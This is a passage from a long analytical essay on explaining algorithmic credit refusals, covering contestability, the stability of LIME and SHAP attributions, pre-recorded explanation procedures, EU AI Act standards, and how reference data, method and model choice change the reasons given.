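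The lender in the example has a reason to prefer the letter about income, which doesn't raise the question of discrimination. A letter that mentions time at an address does, because recent immigrants and people on short leases lose points on that criterion. If the lender failed to record a repayment of £4,000, the applicant should have scored 30, but only the letter about debt would point them to the error.

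What a reason is worth also depends on what happens after someone objects. Wachter and colleagues describe four ways to read the GDPR's right to contest:

- a person decides again and ignores the algorithm;
- a person decides again and takes the algorithm's assessment into account;
- a person checks the data and the processing, and the system decides again;
- the system decides again without any human involvement.

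If an applicant starts over, the reasons for the old decision have no practical effect on the new one. In the other three cases, knowing the reasons helps them point to wrong data or a poor inference.

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that even a perfect explanation is not enough for people to contest a decision, because they also need evidence. He collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. He counted a case as a success if it led to a favourable judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Among the 120 resolved cases, claimants with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without access in 1 of 11. Claimants given precise explanations they could not act on, such as a score of 42 without the pass mark, did about as badly as those given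 no explanation.

These figures do not show that access helps claimants win, and Stewart does not claim that they do. People with strong cases are more likely to sue and to obtain evidence, 17 of the 28 cases without access were still ongoing, and he coded all the cases himself. He also recorded partial access whenever claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so well-founded cases were more likely to be counted as having access.

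His examples do show that a single letter leaves out comparisons across many applicants. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission used such a comparison in its case against the company iTutorGroup to show that the hiring software filtered out older people. The case settled for $365,000. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias.

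### Justifications that conceal the real grounds

The judge in Hildebrandt's example could also leave out the breakfast and write a flawless legal opinion. A bank could similarly write that the applicant's debts are high and that a responsible lender has to consider whether people can repay. High debt would be a good reason to refuse a loan, but it is not the reason for this refusal if the model ignores debt.

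A gap between a judge's stated and actual reasons is tolerable to some extent, because a court of appeal can compare the stated reasons with the evidence and overturn the verdict if they do not support it. A refused borrower usually has nobody who will decide the application afresh, so the bank's explanation protects them only if the bank actually applied the criteria it names.

The justification proposal therefore still requires faithfulness, but less of it. Whether debt accounted for 40% or 60% of the refusal doesn't matter, as long as debt counted and the bank named every criterion that could be unlawful. An examiner with query access can help check this by removing the debt from the application and running it again. If the score stays the same, debt had no influence in that comparison. If the system returns only "approved" or "refused", a second refusal proves little, since the score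 may have risen without reaching the pass mark. A company can also still choose among the justifications that pass the check.

In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) propose presenting reasons as arguments that people can challenge. They describe a legal precedent as three rules, one for the plaintiff, one for the defendant and one that decides which prevails. A lender could likewise state that a steady income counts in the applicant's favour, that debt counts against, and that debt takes priority. The applicant would then have a specific claim to dispute. But a model trained on past loans does not contain such arguments, so someone would have to construct them afterwards, with the same risk that they differ from what the model did. Prajescu and Confalonieri list testing in judicial settings as future research.

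### What people can do with these explanations

Both proposals assume that people can use the reasons they receive. State and colleagues showed specialists in law and AI several kinds of explanation for a credit decision, including SHAP values and contrastive examples, then analysed nine questionnaires and six follow-up interviews. The specialists found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and State and colleagues could not conclude from the results that any one method complies with the GDPR. The specialists' views on whether an explanation complied depended closely on how well it would let people exercise their rights.

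Laypeople are unlikely to find the same charts easier, but a sample of nine selected experts cannot show how common the difficulty is. Lawyers may also notice the absence of details that an ordinary applicant would not look for.

Affected people have different needs from lawyers. Yurrita's *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* uses 21 semi-structured interviews to study what information and procedures affected people need to contest a decision made with a system that detects illegal holiday rentals. Interviews can establish what people ask for, but not whether a particular letter would help them find a mistake. To test that, researchers would have to plant an error in each file, give different letters to randomly chosen groups and count how many people find the error.

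Barocas and colleagues also call for research on what people do after they receive an explanation. They suggest following refused applicants over time to learn which changes led to approval, so lenders could base their advice on what worked for similar applicants.

### Sending several counterfactuals or letting people ask

Wachter and colleagues recommend sending a varied set of counterfactuals. The applicant in the example would learn from the three letters together that the address matters and that moving could be a mistake. But when there are many possible counterfactuals, the lender still has to choose a few, and Wachter and colleagues leave it to future research to determine what makes a set sufficient.

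Applicants could avoid that choice by asking about changes of their own. Barocas and colleagues mention a simulator from the company Credit Karma that lets people explore how changes would affect their credit score. They suggest combining such tools with a varied set of counterfactuals as starting points, since people may otherwise try a few small changes and give up. Stewart wants people to have a legal right to test changes this way before going to court. They would submit modified inputs and see whether the outcome changes, without access to the model's internals. In high-risk areas, a licensed representative would do it for them.

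People can learn more about the model by asking for more counterfactuals. In the example, the three counterfactuals show that £8,000 of income is worth as much as £4,000 of debt or four years at the same address. Anyone who knows that the lender adds up points for these three inputs can then work out its decision on every other applicant. More complex models take many more questions to reconstruct. Wachter and colleagues rely on reasonable limits on the number of counterfactuals to protect trade secrets. Barocas and colleagues doubt that companies worried about their intellectual property, or about applicants gaming the model, will allow much exploration.

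Barocas and colleagues would at least require companies to disclose how they generate their explanations. They also propose considering a fiduciary duty, like the one that obliges lawyers to act in their clients' interests. A lender with such a duty could not choose the letter about income merely to avoid questions about the address. It would still have to find out whether this applicant could more easily earn £8,000 more, repay £4,000 or stay in the same home for another four years.

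## The view that testing and fixed procedures can make explanations dependable

Suppose a bank runs SHAP twice on the same refused application, and the main reason is income the first time and debt the second. Neither the applicant nor the model changed between the runs, so the difference comes from the explanation software. Researchers who develop stability tests treat this difference as measurement error. An analyst can estimate the size of the error, reduce it with more computing, and decline to rank two inputs whose scores are too close to separate. On this view, a regulator could require companies to take these steps and to settle the remaining choices about how explanations are produced before they decide on any application.

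### Why repeated runs differ

With many inputs, programs estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the possible groups of inputs. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, describe the basic version, which draws n groups S₁ to Sₙ and averages how far the expected output moves when input j joins each of them:

$$\hat\phi_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[v(S_i\cup\{j\})-v(S_i)\bigr]$$

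A second run draws different groups, so its average differs slightly. The estimates centre on the exact Shapley value, with a typical error of σ/√n, where n is the number of draws and σ is the standard deviation of the individual movements in the prediction. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many draws. LIME's sampling error shrinks at the same rate.

Suppose that the true attributions are 0.30 for income and 0.27 for debt, that single draws have a spread of 0.5, and that the bank estimates the two inputs independently. With 100 draws for each input, the typical error is 0.5/√100 = 0.05 per attribution and √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.071 for the difference between them. The true difference of 0.03 is less than half of that, so debt wrongly comes out ahead of income in about 34% of runs. To reduce this to 1%, the bank needs enough draws to make the difference 2.33 times its error:

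$$n=\frac{2.33^2\,(0.5^2+0.5^2)}{0.03^2}\approx 3{,}000$$

If the true attributions differed by only 0.003, the bank would need about 300,000 draws. If they were equal, no number of draws would produce a meaningful order.

### How much repeated runs differ in published tests

Explanations vary much more between runs with some methods than with others. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from US census data whether people earn more than $50,000. Patel then explained the predictions for 120 people several times with LIME and with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates all the attributions in a single regression. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across runs than KernelSHAP.

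KernelSHAP queried the model twelve times as often as LIME. It combined 1,500 groups of inputs with 40 people from the reference data, for a total of 60,000 queries, while LIME used 5,000 variants. Using twelve times as many variants should reduce LIME's sampling error by a factor of about 3.5, so the smaller number of queries may account for much of the gap.

Patel also compared the effects of other changes with the variation between runs. The study replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, in six ways, without changing the model's parameters. KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed more than it did between reruns in all six cases, but LIME's did so in only two. In the other four cases, an analyst who ran LIME once before and once after the change could have mistaken noise for an effect of the age bands.

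Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how many of the top places in a ranking a reader can trust. They ran each method 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets, and estimated the distribution of each input's attribution over the runs. To compare two inputs, they use a distance that is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. A ranking is "k-stable" if the distances between the top k inputs all reach a chosen threshold. If the distributions were bell-shaped with the same spread, the distance between income and debt in the example would be 0.38 with 100 draws and 0.95 with 3,000.

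SHAP's attributions were practically identical across runs on two of the four datasets. For a random forest, LIME had at least as many trustworthy places as SHAP in 36% of cases in the heart-disease data, 16% in another dataset and none in the other two. DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals by making random changes, sometimes did little better than random numbers. Conti and colleagues do not conclude that SHAP is always better, because results vary with the data and the model.

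LIME was also less stable than SHAP in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026), which used a different index on business data. On the German Credit dataset, LIME's score ranged from 0.64 for LightGBM to 0.79 for a random forest. A bank therefore can't rely on a stability figure obtained with another model.

### Stability indices for LIME

The simplest test is to repeat the explanation and compare the results. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) present two indices for this purpose, developed at the University of Bologna and the company CRIF. They tried the indices on 56,311 loan records from Italian financial institutions. They used LIME to explain a model with 20 inputs, running it ten times and reporting the seven most important inputs each time.

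The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs include the same inputs. Two runs that share five of their seven inputs score 5/7, or 71%, and the VSI is the average over all 45 pairs of runs. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures whether an input gets a similar weight, or coefficient, each time. The program calculates a 95% confidence interval for each coefficient, a range that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The CSI is the share of pairs whose intervals overlap, averaged over the inputs.

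In one example, Visani and colleagues obtained consistent explanations for a borrower with one set of settings, but a different explanation on each run with another set. Poorly chosen values for the neighbourhood width and a regression penalty caused the instability, and the indices detected it. Ten runs and the calculation of the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, so a bank could run the test for every refusal.

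A high CSI is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the intervals are correct and equally wide, two runs' intervals overlap more than 99% of the time, however few variants LIME draws, because fewer variants also make the intervals wider. A bank could therefore report a CSI near 100 for coefficients that are too imprecise to rank. The index should appear together with the width of the intervals, or with a measure that compares the rankings themselves. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME for document images, uses the average rank correlation ρ over all pairs of R runs:

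$$\text{Consistency}=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho\bigl(\xi^{(a)},\xi^{(b)}\bigr)$$

Here ξ⁽ᵃ⁾ is the list of weights from run a. The result is 1 if every run puts the inputs in the same order.

Other researchers have changed LIME itself. *OptiLIME* (2020) looks for the settings that make LIME most stable while the simple model still fits the original adequately. *Green LIME* (2025) selects the variants with techniques from the design of experiments. Zafar and Khan avoid random sampling by using real cases from the training data. Visani and colleagues accept that this makes LIME stable, but warn that LIME may then approximate the original model badly where there are few training cases. In lending, this would most affect applicants with unusual histories.

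### Exact computation and confidence intervals

SHAP does not need random sampling for a simple scorecard, and TreeSHAP avoids it for models built from decision trees. Each end point of a tree depends only on the few inputs tested to reach it, so TreeSHAP can go through the end points instead of every possible group of inputs. It then adds up the results for all the trees.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) ran TreeSHAP ten times on the same case and found no variation. The variance between runs of KernelSHAP was 0.007. The variance between different models was 0.145, about 20 times larger, and neither exact computation nor more samples can remove it.

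Exact computation is also possible for other models if they have few inputs. Patel's model had 12, which form 4,096 groups. Trying every group with each of the 40 reference people would have taken 163,840 queries, less than three times the number the study used for one sampled explanation. With 20 inputs, the same calculation takes 42 million queries, and sampling becomes hard to avoid.

If the bank does sample, it can report a confidence interval with each attribution. Under the basic method, it estimates the error from the spread of its draws. KernelSHAP and LIME are regressions, and Goldwasser and Hooker describe variance formulas for both. After 100 draws, a typical report in the example would give 0.30 for income, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.40, and 0.27 for debt, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.37. The intervals overlap, so readers can see that the order of the two factors is uncertain.

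Intervals can overlap, however, even when there is little doubt about the order. After 3,000 draws, the intervals still overlap slightly (0.28 to 0.32 and 0.25 to 0.29), but the order is wrong in only 1% of runs. To judge the order, the bank has to compare the difference between the two estimates with the error in that difference.

### Rules that withhold a ranking

Goldwasser and Hooker turn that comparison into a rule. Their program tests whether the highest-ranked input is really ahead of all the others, then whether the second is ahead of the rest, and stops at the first rank it cannot confirm. The user sets the permitted risk of a wrong ranking. In the simplest case, a 5% risk requires the observed difference to be at least 1.96 times its error. The table applies this rule to the income and debt example.

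| Draws per input | Wrong order if the bank always ranks | Wrong order under the rule | Right order under the rule | No ranking under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 0.9% | 6% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.05% | 27% | 73% |
| 3,000 | 1% | under 0.01% | 64% | 36% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

With 100 draws, the rule prevents almost every false ranking, but most applicants get no ranking at all. Even with 3,000 draws, the order is nearly always right, but the bank can confirm it in only about two-thirds of cases.

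Goldwasser and Hooker tested the rule on neural networks for five datasets, with 30 cases from each and 50 runs per case. In every case, the share of runs with a wrongly confirmed ranking stayed within the permitted risk. On the German Credit data, however, with a permitted risk of 5%, for more than a quarter of the cases they could not confirm even the top input, and in the median case they could confirm only the top input. The tests treated the ranking that came up most often over the 50 runs as correct, so a low error rate means that one run agrees with SHAP's long-run answer, not that SHAP describes the model well.

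A bank could respond to an unconfirmed ranking by drawing more samples, but if it tests after every batch and stops at the first success, chance will sometimes produce a false confirmation. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. StableSHAP discards the samples for two inputs that it could not separate, estimates how many new ones it needs, and starts again with those. In one census example, it used only the initial 100 samples for marital status, which was clearly ahead, and took more for inputs that were close together. SPRT-SHAP keeps all its samples but applies a stricter test, which remains valid whenever the user stops.

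StableSHAP confirmed the order of the top two and top five inputs on all five datasets, and its worst error rate equalled the limit the user set, whether 10% or 20%. SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors but failed to confirm the top five for every case in nine of ten tests. A modified LIME also stayed within the limits, with a worst error rate of 8%, but could not confirm the top five on two of the datasets.

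### A procedure that a regulator could require

These tools deal with random variation, but the company could still choose between settings after seeing what each one produces. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the company to record every choice before the first decision. The table lists what the record would contain.

| Recorded in advance | What this prevents |
|---|---|
| Explanation method | Switching between LIME and SHAP after seeing both results |
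| Settings, such as the number of draws and the neighbourhood width | Adjusting the weight of an input, or drawing so few samples that the answer is mostly chance |
| Reference data | Comparing one customer with all applicants and another with accepted customers |
| Coding of the inputs, such as age in years or in bands | Changing an attribution through the data instead of the method |
| Version of the model | Explaining an old decision with a newer model |
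| Random seed | Rerunning the program until a convenient answer appears |

A program generates its random draws from a number called a random seed, and the same seed and software produce the same draws. Suppose the bank in the example would rather blame debt than income and can choose the seed freely. With 100 draws, about a third of its attempts rank debt above income. If it tries five seeds, it has an 87% chance of getting that ranking at least once.

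The company should not be allowed to choose the seed, even in advance, because it could first try several on past applicants. A regulator could supply the seed or require companies to derive it from the application number by a published rule. Patel did something similar, deriving a seed for each person and run so that anyone could reproduce one explanation without repeating the rest. Patel also fixed the settings and metrics in a file before examining the final results, recorded a hash of the model (a short code calculated from its contents), and confirmed at the end that the hash was unchanged. A bank could file a similar record with a supervisory authority, which might later combine it with cryptographic proof that the bank followed it.

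If the bank uses one method for everyone, it can't give a vague explanation to the applicants who seem most likely to sue. Applicants can also compare their refusal letters. If two applicants with the same debts get different reasons, they know the difference comes from their data or from sampling error, not from a different method.

Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires companies to build data protection into their systems, may offer a legal basis for such a procedure. Loredan, in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, argues that the article turns data protection principles into concrete duties, and derives from it a requirement for a general explanation before the decision and an individual one afterwards. A duty to plan explanations in advance could plausibly include a duty to record how the company will compute them, though requiring a specific number of draws would go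 considerably further.

### Technical standards for the AI Act

Details of this kind usually belong in technical standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are drafting standards for the AI Act at the European Commission's request. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, AI systems developed according to it are legally presumed to meet the Act's requirements. This makes standards attractive to companies, which would otherwise have to guess what a regulator will accept.

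The first listed standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. The Commission announced the listing on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. The draft standard most closely related to explanations, prEN 18229-2, covers transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, described it as still under development in July.

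The draft on transparency will contain terminology, requirements and guidance, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It is primarily intended for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A bank that buys its credit-scoring system from another company would normally be a deployer, so the draft is not mainly written for it, even though deployers are the ones who must provide explanations under the AI Act's right to an explanation.

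Two related drafts have been released for public comment. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft on human oversight, was open for comments until 7 October 2026. CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft on logging, went out for comment in May. The logging draft's headings for events that a system must log include dangerous situations, substantial modifications and post-market monitoring. None of the headings is specifically about explanations, but the draft would be a natural place to require a record of the seed and the reference data.

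International standards bodies are further ahead, but their documents are more general. ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 describes objectives and approaches for explainability. ISO/IEC 12792:2025, which Europe has adopted, provides a vocabulary for disclosures about AI systems "rather than prescriptive implementation steps", according to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025). The data sheet from Luxembourg lists no European standard devoted to explanation methods among the major published or planned projects.

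The way these standards are made could further delay detailed rules. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on delayed AI standards if the comment stage ends with a positive result, and to leave the comments for the next version. The first edition may therefore appear unchanged even if an expert objects that the draft covers the reliability of explanations too briefly. The BSI wrote its 2025 paper on the weaknesses of post-hoc explanations partly for experts on committees working on applying the AI Act. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

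### Stable explanations that are still wrong

A fixed procedure can make an unfaithful explanation stable. Suppose a bank's score rises by one point for every £1,000 of income up to £35,000 and stays flat above that. A customer who earns £30,000 is five points short of approval, so a raise of £5,000 would be enough. The recorded procedure is LIME with a very wide neighbourhood, which in effect gives equal weight to incomes from zero to £70,000. The straight line that best fits this range rises by only half a point per £1,000, which implies that the customer needs a raise of £10,000.

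More draws bring LIME closer to that half point, and every rerun gives the same result. The usual measure of fit would not reveal the error either, because the line accounts for 80% of the variation in the score. Visani and colleagues acknowledge that their indices cannot detect such errors. Patel found that LIME's fit stayed almost constant in tests where its attributions changed, so an examiner cannot use the fit to check the attributions.

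In this example, an examiner could find the mistake by entering an income of £35,000 and seeing that the customer passes. Before approving a procedure, a regulator could require companies to check a sample of their explanations in this way, though such checks would not test a ranking of income above debt.

A fixed seed hides sampling error without reducing it. If the bank records the seed and uses 100 draws, about a third of applicants like the one in the example will get the wrong order. An examiner who reruns the program with the recorded seed will get the same wrong order and may take this as confirmation. To see the error, the examiner has to use other seeds. The regulator would therefore have to set a maximum error as well as a seed, or require exact computation where possible.

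Fixing the seed does help applicants who correct their data. If the bank uses the same random draws for the old and new applications, a change in the explanation cannot come from new draws.

The rule that withholds uncertain rankings can also work against applicants. A bank that prefers to reveal little could use few draws and truthfully report that it cannot confirm any ranking. Setting a maximum error would limit this too. When two inputs are still too close to rank, the bank could name both without ordering them, which would give the applicant more to check than naming neither.

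Whoever writes the procedure still has to choose its contents. If companies write it, a bank can pick the reference data that produce the most convenient reasons across all its customers, and then use those data consistently. If a regulator writes it, the regulator needs grounds for comparing refused customers with all applicants rather than with accepted ones, and the mathematics of sampling error doesn't provide them.

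## How much explanations depend on the choice of method, reference data and model

More computing makes repeated runs of one method agree, but it does not help in choosing the reference data, method or model, because each of these choices changes the quantity being calculated. A model with only two inputs shows how much can depend on these choices, since its SHAP values need no sampling.

### One refusal compared with two populations

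A lender's model outputs 1 (refuse) for applicants who have both a short credit history and high debt, and 0 (approve) for everyone else. In the reference data, 80% of people have a short history and 20% have high debt, and the two traits are independent, so the model would refuse 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of them. For an applicant with both traits, SHAP therefore divides the difference between the applicant's output and the average output, 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, between the two inputs.

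There are only two orders in which to add the inputs. If the history comes first, the expected output rises from 0.16 to 0.20, because only the 20% with high debt would then be refused. Adding the debt takes it from 0.20 to 1. If the debt comes first, the expected output rises from 0.16 to 0.80, and the history adds the last 0.20. The SHAP values are the averages over the two orders:

$$\phi_{\text{history}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.20-0.16)+(1-0.80)\bigr]=0.12,\qquad \phi_{\text{debt}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.80-0.16)+(1-0.20)\bigr]=0.72$$

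High debt is clearly the main reason with this reference population, but if 20% of the reference population had a short history and 80% had high debt, the two values would swap and the short history would become the main reason.

| Reference data | Value for short history | Value for high debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% short histories, 20% high debt | 0.12 | 0.72 | High debt |
| 50% short histories, 50% high debt | 0.375 | 0.375 | Neither |
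| 20% short histories, 80% high debt | 0.72 | 0.12 | Short history |

If p is the share of people in the reference data with short histories and q the share with high debt, the SHAP value for debt exceeds the value for history by p − q. SHAP therefore gives more weight to whichever trait is rarer in that data, even though the model treats both traits alike.

Suppose two lenders buy this model from the same company. One has many student customers, who mostly have short histories and little debt. The other mainly serves older homeowners with large mortgages. If the applicant applies to both and each lender compares them with its own customers, the first will blame the debt and the second will blame the short history, though neither has made a mistake.

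Some changes to the reference data don't change how the traits rank. If the first lender compares the applicant only with people the model accepts, the values become 0.14 for history and 0.86 for debt, so debt remains the main reason. A letter that named both traits without ranking them would be the same for either population. But real models often have dozens of inputs, and a short letter has to omit most of them.

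### How often the main reason changes in credit data

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often this happens in simulated credit records. They trained a model on 100,000 artificial applicants, set the pass mark to refuse the riskiest 20%, and explained 400 refusals in each of five repetitions. They sorted the inputs into six groups, such as late payments and revolving credit (credit cards and similar accounts), which was few enough to calculate the Shapley values for each comparison exactly.

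Each refused applicant was compared with 50 people who had narrowly passed. In one version the 50 were picked at random, and in the other they were the people whom the model's decision trees sorted most similarly to the applicant. Switching between the two versions changed the main reason given for the refusal for 32% of refused applicants.

One of these applicants had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of their credit limit. The random group also used 53% on average, but only about half had ever been late with a payment, so late payments scored 1.87 and revolving credit −0.07. Everyone in the similar group had been late with a payment, but they used only 27% of their limits, so the score for late payments fell to 0.61 and the score for revolving credit rose to 1.14. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change in scores was unusually large.

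The random group was a sample of 50, so chance may account for part of the 32%. But both groups consisted of people who had only just passed. The official interpretation of the US rules on adverse-action notices also allows lenders to compare a refused applicant with all applicants, who probably differ more from either group than the two groups differ from each other.

Other researchers found that the reference data mattered much less. According to *RelShap* (2026), the choice has a negligible effect as long as the training data and the full data have similar distributions. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) explained a house-price model using a random sample, a summary of the data and the full training set of 16,512 cases in turn as the reference, and got very similar results. A reference built from counterfactuals gave a quite different explanation. These findings are compatible with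 the 32%, because samples of the same population should give similar explanations, while samples of different populations may not.

Attributions of similar size can still rank inputs differently. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a summary of the reference data from Give Me Some Credit, a public loan dataset. The summary consisted of typical cases found by k-means, a clustering method. Repeated runs agreed closely, and the attributions differed little in size from those calculated with the full data. But in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model, the top three inputs differed from the full-data result by more than a preset threshold. For a decision tree, the figure was 89% with the summary and 6% with random samples of 100 people. A lender that used the summary would get stable explanations, but they would often give different reasons from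 those based on its full data.

### Disagreement between methods

Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one person's prediction in Adult-Income, a dataset from the 1994 US census. The model was a boosted tree that predicted with 87% accuracy whether people earned more than $50,000. Exact SHAP gave age a large share of the attribution, while DiCE, which derives its attributions from counterfactuals, gave the most weight to capital gains. LIME and a second version of SHAP each produced a different pattern. They also published results for the first six people in the test data, so readers can see cases that were not hand-picked. But LIME and DiCE both use random sampling, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the method from sampling error.

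In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods on COMPAS data, with seven inputs, and German Credit data, with twenty. To limit random variation, they ran the sampling methods until the results settled, or with far more samples than researchers usually recommend. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, possibly because twenty inputs can be ordered in many more ways than seven.

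One of their measures, the share of the top five inputs that two methods have in common, makes the COMPAS explanations look more alike than they are. With only seven inputs to choose from, any two sets of five share at least three, and random sets share 71% of their inputs on average, so even a fairly high score can reflect little real agreement.

Four of the six methods use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. A lender whose model uses decision trees would not normally use these methods. Only one of the 15 pairs, LIME and KernelSHAP, contains no gradient method, so the 10 negative pairs are weak evidence about the choice that many lenders face.

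*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares LIME and SHAP on credit data. Of the 17 inputs, eight appeared in the top ten of both methods, compared with about six expected by chance. But the two methods' rankings of those eight were only weakly correlated, and the correlation was not statistically significant. LIME's most important input, whether the applicant owns their home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. These rankings cover the whole dataset, so random errors in single explanations should partly cancel out.

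Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had encountered disagreement between explanation methods in their work. In a separate study, the researchers showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. US guidance on adverse-action notices does not settle the choice for lenders either, because it requires no single method for selecting reasons (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026).

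It is risky to treat agreement between two explanation methods as a sign that both are right, because a developer may have trained the model to make them agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control the amount of disagreement when they train a model.

### The reply that methods answer different questions

Many researchers see nothing wrong with these disagreements. SHAP describes how a person differs from a reference population, LIME describes how the model behaves around that person, and a counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the decision. Two methods contradict each other only if they answer the same question differently. In the example of the short history and high debt, each of these questions has a definite answer.

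| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What mainly distinguishes the refused applicant from the lender's student customers? | High debt |
| What mainly distinguishes them from the other lender's homeowners? | Short history |
| Would a longer history alone have led to approval? | Yes |
| Would lower debt alone have led to approval? | Yes |
| Would either trait alone have led to a refusal? | No |

*Do not explain without context* (2021) argues that in credit scoring, if SHAP uses all the training data as reference data, it explains why a customer's prediction differs from the average, which is not the same as explaining why the customer was refused. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) points out that an input can then seem to have helped a refused applicant because their value is better than a typical person's in the data. This tells the applicant neither which inputs mattered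 most for the refusal nor how to change the outcome, so the paper proposes using counterfactuals as the reference data instead.

Conflicting explanations can all be true if they answer different questions, but someone still has to choose the question. Bordt and colleagues anticipated the objection that their four methods measure different things, and replied that this was their point. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) lists several possible reference points for a refused loan, including the nearest point at which the model would have accepted the applicant. Its method works with any of them, and the paper deliberately leaves the choice open. If a lender compares a customer with students and gives high debt as the main reason for refusal, the customer does not learn of the comparison from that reason.

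A lender could at least make its explanation true as written by stating the comparison: "Compared with our other applicants, your debt is unusually high." But most customers also want to know what would happen if they paid off some of the debt, and an attribution may not show this.

### What an attribution reveals about the effect of a change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP values cannot in general be used to tell how a change in an input would change the score. For example, two models that use only income might both give a customer on £30,000 a score of 10 and have an average score of 29 over the reference data. With a single input, the SHAP value is the score minus the average, so income gets −19 in both models. But around £30,000, each extra £1,000 of income raises the score by one point in the first model and lowers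 it by one point in the second. A raise of £2,000 would take the customer to 12 in the first model and 8 in the second, and nobody could predict this difference from the SHAP values.

The theorem applies to every method that is complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference data. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, the attribution for income depends only on the income function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties.

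Imagine an adviser who sees only the attributions and has to say whether raising an input would raise the score. Let a be the adviser's lowest chance of being right among models where it would, and b the lowest chance among models where it would not. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$a+b\le 1$$

Tossing a coin already achieves a = b = ½, so the attributions guarantee no improvement on guessing.

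The proof makes two assumptions. First, the reference data must include someone outside the range of changes being considered, which is nearly always the case. Second, the models that the adviser cannot rule out in advance must include functions made of a few straight pieces that can bend where needed. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this condition, but linear models do not, and attributions usually describe linear models correctly. A lender can require that its score never falls as income rises, which rules out the second model in the example. Even then, the SHAP value would not show whether a small raise changes the score, since the score could be flat around £30,000 and rise only at higher incomes.

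The theorem describes the worst case, so attributions could still work well for the models that companies train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on eight standard tabular and image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at detecting inputs that barely affected it. On simple tabular data, LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input being explained could do better.

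People should not treat SHAP's division of the score as advice, even if the division is correct. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the question and then querying the model many times. For the customer on £30,000, a lender would enter slightly higher incomes and read off the scores, as it would to check a counterfactual.

### Models that agree on the decision but not on the reasons

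A lender can also get different reasons by using a different model, even if the question, method and reference data stay the same. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest to predict how patients' diabetes would progress. The models were about equally accurate, at 71% and 74%, and agreed on 94% of their predictions. For one patient, both models made the same prediction, but SHAP explained it differently for each model.

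Counterfactuals also depend on the model. On German Credit, where each person had more than 100 counterfactuals, Bordt and colleagues used a boosted tree model to generate a varied set for a typical person, then tested the set on a logistic regression that was almost as accurate. Fewer than half would also have led the second model to accept the applicant. On breast cancer data, a linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed a single input, while a random forest with a similarly low error had none.

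These experiments show that such differences exist, but not how common they are. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of them are unavoidable when inputs are strongly correlated. They consider three properties of a ranking: it reflects the model, it stays the same when the company retrains the model, and it ranks every pair of inputs. The proof is short:

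1. Income and the ratio of debt to income carry much the same information, so one good model can rely more on income and another more on the ratio.
2. A ranking that reflects each model has to put income first for one and the ratio first for the other.
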